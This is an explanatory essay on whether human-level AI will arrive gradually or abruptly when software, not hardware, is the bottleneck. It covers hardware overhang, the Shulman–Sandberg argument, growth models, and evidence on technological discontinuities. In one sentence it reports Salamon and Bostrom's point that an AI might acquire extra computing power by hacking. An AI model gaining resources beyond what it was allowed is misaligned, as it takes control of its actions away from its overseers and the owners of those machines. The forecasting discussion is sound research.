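# Timing and abruptness of AI progress when hardware is not the limiting factor

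## Hardware, software and what counts as an abrupt change

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasts of when it will arrive and what would happen next depend partly on what holds progress back. One possible obstacle is hardware, or compute, which is the processing power available for AI, measured in operations. The other is software, which here means everything that determines what AI does with given hardware, including algorithms, training methods, data and code. Progress is hardware-limited when the main obstacle is too little compute, and software-limited when it is missing ideas and the research needed to find them.

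When software limits AI progress, chip makers keep producing faster and cheaper processors while researchers look for the right program. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) consider what the accumulated processors could do once that program exists. They link the date of human-level AI to the speed of the change that follows.

### One model, two ways to improve it

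ResNet-152 is a neural network that sorts photographs by what they show. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts using examples. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 operations to classify one image and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

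Suppose a laboratory wants a more accurate image classifier. It can keep the design and use more compute, training a larger network on more photographs. Or it can hold the compute at 10^19 operations and look for an algorithm that is more accurate with the same amount. A better algorithm could also reach the old accuracy with less compute. Researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

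Hardware and software progress are hard to separate in practice. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) describes several ways they interact. Faster processors let the same algorithm handle bigger networks and data sets. Some software advances let one system run on many processors at once, so how much hardware a project can use depends on its software. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for algorithms. Some apparent software progress may therefore be an indirect result of faster hardware.

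The same processors therefore do different jobs at different times. Training compute makes a model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs the finished model. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. For example, training ResNet-152 once took enough operations to classify a billion images. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that training a very intelligent machine costs a great deal but the next one costs very little, because its owners can copy the first machine's memory into it.

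### When, how suddenly, and how fast afterwards

A forecast can be right about when human-level AI arrives but wrong about how it arrives and what follows. People may see it coming because a long run of systems gets steadily closer to human ability, or it may arrive without that warning. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is abrupt if it lasts months or less, and gradual if it lasts many years.

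In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) estimated the arrival of human-level AI separately from the speed of what would follow. He allowed centuries for its arrival. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He allowed decades for the further steps, to AI more intelligent than any human and then to AI as far above people as people are above mice, though he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess. An allowance of decades covers both a gradual takeoff and a fairly fast one.

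Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more concerned with the moment of arrival. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He also expected very fast change afterward, but a surprise need not lead to fast change. A laboratory could unexpectedly build a human-level system that occupies the largest computer in the world, and then wait years for enough chips to run a second copy.

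### The hardware argument

For several decades the best-known forecasts of human-level AI started from the falling price of computing. Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of one argument to Vinge, Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and set it out in steps:

1. Exponential improvement in hardware will make processing power greater than the human brain's inexpensive within the next several decades.
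2. Once such power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's (2010) blog post about the talk in which the pair presented their work, used looser dates (cheap processors by about 2040, AI within 30 years of that) and added the premise that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one.

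Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He based this partly on the history of AI. According to his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second (MIPS), because the field had little money and many more groups to share it. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise continuous speech and steer vehicles across the country. He compared this with chess, where computer companies lent programmers their best machines throughout both periods and programs kept improving.

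This is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of hardware. Moravec's account of chess includes a handful of good ideas, stores of analysed openings and endings, and careful tuning, as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view in the 1970s, holding that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy jokingly estimated these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

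The forecast by Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, fits the argument less well. In it, cheap hardware determines the pace of progress only once a general theory of problem solving exists. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. But he called the missing theory "the most critical bottleneck" and estimated that it would take 1 to 50 years, more probably 2 to 25.

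For the period after that he wrote down a small growth model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at a rate R adds artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

A larger community makes computing cheaper faster:

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

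dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

and the squared term drives c to infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices (R = 0.1), that takes about 11 years; at R = 1 it takes under five. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, though he still thought a hundredfold growth within the 11 years very likely. On his prices, 10,000 brain-equivalent machines would cost 100 million dollars forty years on, and ten million dollars a year from then would put the breakdown point at around 2036.

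Vinge based his own forecast "largely" on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he added that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, and that in that case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This remark, which he did not develop, describes a software-limited path in which there is spare hardware before the software is ready.

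### Where the brain comparison stands

The amount of computing a brain does is still uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina by volume, so Moravec estimated that it does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions a second. He found support in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that computing power. He assumed that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The comparison is weak support for the estimate because there is no independent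 evidence for that fraction.

Moravec's estimate had also changed. By his later account, it began in the 1970s at 10^12 operations a second, based on a count of switching events, then rose to 10^13 when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10^14 when he scaled by volume. Other people's estimates differed far more. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion.

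Carlsmith's report is much more thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, its energy use, artificial systems that do what some part of the brain does and, briefly, communication within the brain. He judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He calls these figures back-of-the-envelope and notes that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

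Carlsmith priced the V100, a processor for AI work, at about $10,000 in 2020. It performs around 10^14 operations a second, so ten of them, costing $100,000, reach his central estimate. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, exceeded that estimate some 400 times over. The high end of his range, 10^21 operations a second, would have required ten million V100s. These are 2020 prices, and hardware has improved since. The premise about hardware therefore looks broadly right on the central estimate, and has since before 2020 if "inexpensive" means affordable to a company. At 2020 prices, it was not yet right by Moravec's standard of a $1,000 machine, which he expected before 2030.

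Operations per second are only one requirement. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer to keep its processors busy. More importantly, all these figures are for running a brain-like system. Training one takes far more computation, as ResNet-152 illustrates, and the classic forecasts mostly left training out.

### Fast machines do not come with programs

The usual objection is to the second premise. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made it most bluntly in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), arguing that if computers are to design their own successors, someone must first write the software that starts the process, and people "have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought ordinary software was, if anything, getting worse as processors got better. Indexing the files on his laptop had once taken an hour; ten years later, on a far faster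 machine, it ran overnight. Lanier blamed this partly on mathematics, since doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. He attributed the rest to components that improve at different rates and to old code that breaks when programmers build on it.

Chalmers reached a similar view from the history of AI. He wrote that the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close, so hardware trends were a poor guide to timing. He noted that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was also sceptical of extrapolating from hardware and of forecasts measured in decades. In remarks that Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* reproduces, Hofstadter said he would have been extremely upset if the field had come anywhere near human intelligence in thirty years, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep. He later changed his mind. After large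 language models arrived, he called the prospect of AI far more intelligent than people terrifying, in the interview behind *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

The objection is logically sound, since no number of processors implies a program. How much it counts against the second premise depends on whether people have to write the program themselves, and on that question Lanier's essay looks weaker now than when it was published. He conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Moravec had described the speech programs two years earlier, and their distinguishing feature was that they learned from hundreds of hours of recordings, which slower machines could not have processed. Carlsmith states the general principle that training turns compute and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026),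 a list prepared for an interview, takes Moravec's "vindication" for granted.

That goes a little too far, because someone still had to invent training methods that keep improving as compute grows, and the hardware argument gives no reason to expect those methods within two decades of cheap processors. Learning does mean that the date depends on the compute needed for training and experiments, and a comparison with the running brain is little help in estimating that amount.

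### Two ways for hardware not to be the limit

The statement that hardware does not limit AI can mean two things, and the evidence for them is different.

When hardware is not the limiting factor, human-level AI may arrive during a hardware overhang, meaning that more compute already exists than one such AI needs. Its developers could use the spare compute as soon as the software exists, either to run many copies or to run one faster, even if the AI cannot improve itself. The size of the overhang depends on how many processors people have built and can obtain by then, and on how many one system needs.

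Saying that hardware is not the limiting factor can also mean that AI could keep improving without new hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI software, the improved AI does that research better, and progress accelerates even though the number of chips stays fixed. This needs no overhang, because even if the first such system used every chip its developer owns, it might still find an algorithm that does the same work on a tenth of them. The process can go far only if AI software is still very inefficient when it begins. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, once AI can automate AI research, efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (10^6 to 10^16) before reaching its limits. That range is an input to the paper's model, and nobody has measured it.

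Solomonoff's equations describe neither case. His artificial researchers make the price of computing fall faster, and if that price stopped falling, their community would grow by only a fixed amount each year. Much of the older writing about runaway AI also relies on new hardware. In a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes, for example, machines double their own speed after two years, again after one, and again after six months.

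A hardware overhang can run out. If a laboratory found a human-level program that needed only a thousandth of its processors, it could run a thousand copies as researchers almost at once. They might keep making rapid progress, or they might use up the easy improvements and slow down until someone built more chips. The outcome would depend on how quickly new software ideas get harder to find.

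## The argument that a late arrival would be abrupt

In a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg argued that if missing software delays human-level AI, its arrival will probably be abrupt. *Why early singularities are softer*, which Sandberg posted the day after the talk, goes through the argument step by step.

### What forty years of faster computers had achieved

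Much of the talk dealt with the disputed premise that cheap hardware would soon bring the software for human-level AI. According to Sandberg's post, the link between hardware and AI performance was weak in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision, evolving new algorithms and using larger data sets. They had also helped indirectly, because the spread of computing drew more clever people into computer science. But better software often seemed to bring larger jumps in performance.

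Sandberg also said that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold, or one doubling every 16 months, and the number of people in computer science had grown about 20-fold. He saw no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

He attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, which are steps that must be done in order and that extra workers can't speed up. The necessary algorithms are rare inventions, and they did not seem to come much faster in 2010 than they had decades earlier. Researchers also have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before taking the next step. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten, even though the total labor is the same. If he was right, progress toward AI would be slow and intermittent, and possibly unpredictable.

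The evidence for this is weaker than the figures make it look. Nobody has a scale of machine intelligence for judging whether a billionfold gain in hardware produced a large or small improvement. The gain was also in the power of computers generally, and Moravec noted that AI programs did not get all of it. He looked at much the same decades and concluded nearly the opposite, that hardware sets the pace of progress. Results on small computers could also have been poor because the best methods only start to work at large scale.

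Experience since 2010 fits Moravec's reading better, since AI has progressed quickly while developers rapidly increased the compute they use. This evidence is not conclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software research also grew over this period and that the two effects are hard to separate. The rest of the argument concerns what would follow if software were the limit, so someone can accept it without believing that software is the limit.

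### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

*Why early singularities are softer* treats an AI's effective intelligence, once the program exists, as proportional to the fast hardware it gets. The owners might use that hardware to run the AI faster, make it more capable, or run more copies of it. Greater effective intelligence then means a bigger and faster intelligence explosion.

"Proportional" is a strong assumption, since a thousand copies may be worth much less than a thousand times one copy. Sandberg's serial bottleneck also seems to apply. If 10,000 human researchers cannot finish in one year what 1,000 finish in ten, artificial researchers working at human speed would have the same problem. Running each one faster would help more than adding copies.

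The remaining question is how much hardware people will have when the first human-level AI appears. If hardware has been the limit, researchers have known roughly what to build and have been waiting for a big enough machine, so the first AI should need nearly as much hardware as any project can afford. Sandberg pictured it running on the future equivalent of Sequoia, an American supercomputer, or of Google's servers. Such a project would have little computing power left to run more copies, so the intelligence explosion would at first grow only as fast as computing power got cheaper, under Moore's law or whatever trend had replaced it.

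If software is the limiting factor, hardware passes the level needed for human-level AI and keeps improving while researchers still lack the necessary ideas. By the time they find those ideas, even ordinary projects have much more computing power than human-level AI requires (a "hardware overhang"), so progress can be very abrupt.

An optimist about software should therefore expect human-level AI early, with a fairly gradual start to what follows, while a pessimist should expect a late, abrupt arrival. Sandberg concluded that it looks "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion.

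Critics of the hardware argument such as Lanier and Chalmers had good reasons to think that fast processors would not produce the right programs by themselves. But if hardware improves on schedule anyway, spare hardware accumulates during any delay those reasons imply, which would make AI's eventual arrival more abrupt. No surplus builds up if AI is late because chips stopped improving, or because a human-level program needs far more computing than anyone estimated.

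Sandberg called the idea "a pretty general argument and maybe not too deep". He still thought a late, abrupt arrival would be dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after decades of disappointment, and whoever was ahead would have a reason to compromise on safety.

### Twenty years of waiting

Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that a project can just afford the hardware to run one human-level AI today. If the software already exists, the project can run one copy now, and the same budget will pay for two copies in two years, four in four years, and 1,024 in 20 years, after ten doublings. If the software takes another 20 years to find, the project will go from running no copies to running 1,024 on the first day it has the software.

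Both histories reach the same number of copies in the same year, but in one, people have had two decades to get used to human-level AI while it was scarce, and in the other they have had no time.

In general, if the software arrives d years after the hardware is good enough, and computing power per dollar doubles every T years, the same money runs

N = 2^(d/T)

copies. The result depends heavily on T. Solomonoff's forecast used a doubling time of four years, and with that figure a 20-year delay gives 32 copies.

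| Delay of the software | Copies if computing per dollar doubles every 2 years | Copies if it doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | about 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 32 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | about 180 |

The owners could also use the hardware to run one AI faster. If it thought 1,024 times as fast, it would do a year of human thinking in about eight and a half hours. Running extra copies could not shorten a chain of reasoning in this way. But most programs do not speed up in proportion to the number of processors, and the AI would still have to wait for experiments.

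The calculation assumes that the program researchers find late would need the same computing power as the one they might have found early. But researchers who have had plenty of hardware for 20 years may well write a program that uses a lot of it, which would make N smaller.

The fall in price also means that after 20 years, a project with about a thousandth of the original budget can afford to run one copy. The discovery could then come from a small group that nobody is watching.

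### Good's short transition

Parts of the argument are much older than 2010. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote about an "explosion" of machine design, which does not depend on spare hardware. But Good also argued that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short.

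In Good's version, the abruptness comes from a threshold. Adding hardware makes little noticeable difference until the machines reach the critical size and suddenly become valuable, so people get no warning. Good therefore thought it was especially important to simulate AI on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

There can be "a great many" machines soon after the first only if the later ones are cheap, and Good's views on this are mixed. His 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is about a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He thought it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that it would be extremely expensive. Such a machine belongs in the early, gradual branch, because a project that has spent all it can on one machine cannot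 afford a second.

Good (1962) had already raised the possibility that programming techniques would not be enough to produce computers that people could program in ordinary typed language. He thought engineers might have to build machines that resembled the brain, with partly random networks inside them. If so, the world's stock of ordinary computers would not have counted as an overhang, because the new kind of AI could not have used it. Similarly, present-day chips are an overhang for a future method only if that method runs well on them.

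*The Intelligence Explosion*, by Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom, took up the idea soon after the Munich talk and cited Shulman and Sandberg for it. Salamon and Shulman both worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. If so, by the time someone designs the software, there may be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed. Biological brains run at a fixed rate, but an AI's owner can move it to any faster machine that becomes available.

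Salamon and Bostrom also wrote that an AI's owners could keep buying computing power for more copies until the next copy earned less than its computing cost, and that an AI might obtain machines in other ways, such as hacking. This makes the potential overhang larger than in the calculation above, which held the budget fixed. It includes all the hardware that a project can buy, rent or steal, although heavy buying would push up the price. They thought that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was comparatively small, "although non-negligible". Besides spare hardware, their reasons included the ease of editing and testing software minds and the possibility that AI would improve itself.

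### A new method that needs few chips

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a modern version of the argument. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting human text. Byrnes does not expect them ever to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to find a different learning method, closer to the brain's, that is much more powerful and needs surprisingly little compute. He thinks that by then the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed.

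In the calculation above, the number of copies grew because hardware became cheaper. For Byrnes, it grows mainly because the new method needs much less hardware. A method that needs a thousandth of the compute would increase the number of copies as much in one day as 20 years of doublings.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. About 25,000 genes specify the brain and the rest of the body, so the brain's design cannot be enormously complicated. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets, all with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not yet found.

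From there he guesses that a human-level AI running at human speed would need about one consumer graphics card, even for training, and that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used for the largest LLMs in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use ten or so data-centre chips and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take zero to 30 more person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years. He notes that the same step takes millions of person-years of research in AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025.

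Byrnes expects this stage to be short because the new method would not learn by imitation. An LLM gets good quickly by copying what people have written, but he thinks it is then limited by what people know. He compares the new method with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. He therefore expects a brain-like AI to look unimpressive for a long time, and the changes that brought it to human level would soon take it further. His argument doesn't require the AI to improve its own software, though he thinks that could also happen and would only shorten an already short period.

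He cannot think of an obstacle that would let early versions of the method do impressive work, keep them from reaching superintelligence, and take a long time to remove. He challenges anyone who expects a smooth path to name one.

Compute is an obvious candidate, and his evidence does not rule it out. A small genome limits how long the description of the brain's algorithm can be, but a short program can still take an enormous amount of computing to run. Memory may also be a problem. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to a one-byte parameter, which is only a rough guess, the AI needs about 100 trillion bytes of memory, thousands of times what a consumer graphics card holds.

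Byrnes's argument also has little historical support. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

His expectation that LLMs would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, has held up less well. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If LLMs do reach human level, the first such systems will need a great deal of compute, so Byrnes's scenario will not describe their arrival. A much more efficient method could still appear afterwards, perhaps with LLMs doing the research, and even more chips would then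 be available to run it. Byrnes estimates that the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

### Spare capacity without a wait

An overhang can come from a delay or an unusually efficient discovery, but it can also appear when hardware is scarce and a developer uses every chip it can get. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the machines that trained the first human-level AI could run many copies of it as soon as training ended.

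The number of copies follows from the size of the training run. If training takes C operations over t seconds, the developer's machines perform C/t operations a second. If one copy needs i operations a second, the same machines run

N = C / (t × i)

copies. Suppose that training takes 10^25 operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds. This is a plausible duration, since Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. The machines then perform about 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second. If a copy needs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, they can run nearly 1,200 copies.

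That is slightly more than the 20-year delay produced, even though this case involves no delay. The 10^25 operations are an illustration, because no one knows how much training a human-level AI will need. If training takes more operations, N rises unless the run also takes longer or each copy needs more computing power. A developer that trains in 50 days needs twice as many chips and can then run twice as many copies.

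This changes the argument about an early arrival. Sandberg expected a hardware-limited project to have little computing power left for further copies of the AI. That would be right if the AI needed the whole machine to run. But if the project needed the whole machine only for training, there is an overhang in the early case too, and the start of the takeoff need not be as gradual as he thought. The early case would still differ from the late one in that few other projects would have enough hardware to train a rival system, whereas after a long delay many would.

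The developer also could not use the same chips to run 1,200 copies and train a successor at the same time, and the copies would need compute for their experiments.

### How many researchers today's chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this overhang for a real company. LLMs produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the estimate is the number of tokens a developer could generate in a day divided by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work.

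OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. For a researcher's day, Chan and colleagues use a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. If a researcher's day corresponds to 5 million tokens, the answer is 2 million researchers, and if it corresponds to 50,000 tokens, it is 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

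Forethought's discussion of a software intelligence explosion gives a lower figure. It starts from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to 900,000 researchers, somewhat below the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a count of tokens measures total output and does not distinguish 20 million AIs at human speed from 200,000 that are a hundred times as fast. The faster workforce would be much more useful for research with many serial steps.

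The estimate depends most on running costs. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI with expert-level research ability would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost much more if the model were larger or needed to reason for longer before each step. If a day of expert work took 100 times as much computing, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers. At 1,000 times it would fall to 20,000, which is still more than any AI company employs. At the low end of the range, 1,000 times as much computing would reduce the AI workforce to only 2,000, and the overhang would be small.

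High running costs might not last. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running an LLM at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, an AI that cost 1,000 times too much would become affordable in about one to three years. But the workforce would grow over that period instead of appearing all at once, so the arrival would be less abrupt.

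The calculation works only if a future system can do a day's research with about half a million tokens. The models in the benchmark produced that many in up to eight hours, but they did not necessarily do as much as a good researcher does in a day. The calculation also uses OpenAI's entire inference capacity, most of which the company would presumably have to take from its customers. This matters less, because a tenth of the capacity would still be enough for 2 million researchers on the central estimate.

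## How far the argument weakens confidence in a slow, smooth path

Besides spare hardware, Sandberg's conclusion requires that the chips be of little use until someone finds the missing idea, that the idea come in one large piece, that extra copies speed up research a great deal, and that hardware keep improving throughout the wait. There are reasonable doubts about all four conditions, and someone who shares enough of them can expect human-level AI to arrive late but smoothly.

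### Weaker AI uses the hardware first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a continuous path. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anybody builds the real thing. That version would already be enormously valuable, so its owners would run it on every processor they could get, and economic growth would speed up almost as much as it would with human-level AI. If so, there will be no store of idle chips when human-level AI arrives.

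A company can still use busy chips by shutting down the old system and running the new one on the same machines, so there may be as many copies on the first day as in Sandberg's version. How much those copies add depends on how useful the old system was. Switching raises total output by a quarter if the old system did 80% as much useful work per chip as the new one, and a hundredfold if it did 1% as much. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how useful the second-best system will be.

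Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks an AI slightly worse than a powerful one may be nearly useless. His commentary on Christiano's essay, published in their 2021 exchange, gives the examples of a nuclear reactor just short of critical and the Wright brothers' early prototypes. In a reactor, each atom that splits causes some average number of further splits. If that number is 0.99, one split leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. The two reactors differ only slightly by this measure, but the one at 0.99 produces almost no power. An AI that lacks one necessary idea could be like this, and extra processors would not help it much. The learning method that Byrnes expects somebody to discover would be such an idea.

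Experience with LLMs so far supports Christiano's view. They still fall short of the best human researchers in important ways, yet companies have filled data centres with them and given them a growing share of research work. If human-level AI comes from improving these systems, it will replace something already useful. But this is weak evidence about a method nobody has found yet, whose early versions might be useless for years.

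Even if Christiano is right about a slow takeoff, it may be short. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and he expects the whole process to take only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. That progress is continuous, but much faster than a gradual takeoff, which would take many years.

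### One missing idea or many

The overhang also appears more slowly if the missing software consists of many small ideas. Suppose the first human-level program needs all of a company's processors, and the best possible program would need only a thousandth of them. A single discovery that closed the gap would take the company from one copy to about 1,000 overnight. If closing it takes ten discoveries, each halving the compute that a copy needs, and one arrives each year, the same growth takes ten years. The number of copies would double every year, which is quick but not sudden.

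Small ideas can still have a sudden effect if none of them works without the others. An aeroplane needs a wing, a light enough engine and a means of control, and a machine with only two of the three can't fly. A single better algorithm can also bring a large improvement. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million, roughly 25,000 times fewer. But a field can make only a few discoveries like that before its methods approach the best possible ones.

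Reasoning about AI alone can't settle whether progress will be slow and smooth, because nobody knows which ideas are missing. The history of other technologies gives some indication of how often progress comes in large jumps.

### How often technologies have jumped

The most systematic evidence is in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and chess programs. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, chose something measurable about each, and gathered historical data on it.

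AI Impacts measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. The expected record today is 610. If a new invention reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend regular enough to make the departure clear.

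| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons, and a bridge in New York.

AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The figure also covers long histories, and on average a trend had one large, robust jump per 1,000 years. Only 1.4% of new data points in a trend produced one. In a separate assessment, AI Impacts called the default chance of a large jump "quite low". It found the arguments for treating human-level AI as an exception uncompelling, though "not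 decisively so".

A threshold of 100 years is a strange one for the overhang argument, however. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, 100 years of progress multiplies it by about 10^15. The 1,024 copies that appear after a 20-year delay are only 20 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts would put a 20-year jump in its smaller category, and 42% of its trends had at least one robust jump of 10 years or more. The study is therefore weaker evidence against an overhang than its count of ten events suggests.

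Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, and these produced 73 of the 88 jumps. A builder can often push one feature far ahead by neglecting others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which apparently never filled its cargo holds. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and these had only two jumps, neither large. General intellectual ability seems more like a product's main job than like a ship's weight, so large jumps in it may be less likely, but six trends are weak evidence.

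The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years of progress. The error rate in image recognition also didn't jump by that much when AlexNet, a neural network that many people remember as a breakthrough, won a contest in 2012. However, the image data covered only two earlier years, which is too few to give a good idea of the trend. Both fields also had working programs all along, so they match the situation Christiano describes rather than the one that worries Yudkowsky.

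The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic comes closest to an overhang among Grace's cases. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Speed had improved before aeroplanes had the range to use it on this route, much as hardware would improve before there was software to take advantage of it.

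Aviation as a whole progressed much more smoothly. People had flown shorter distances for 16 years, so the jump appeared only in the one record that required a long range. A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, and Grace points out that an observer could have forecast it by watching the speed and range of rockets. A hardware overhang would be harder to forecast, since nobody can measure how many ideas are missing.

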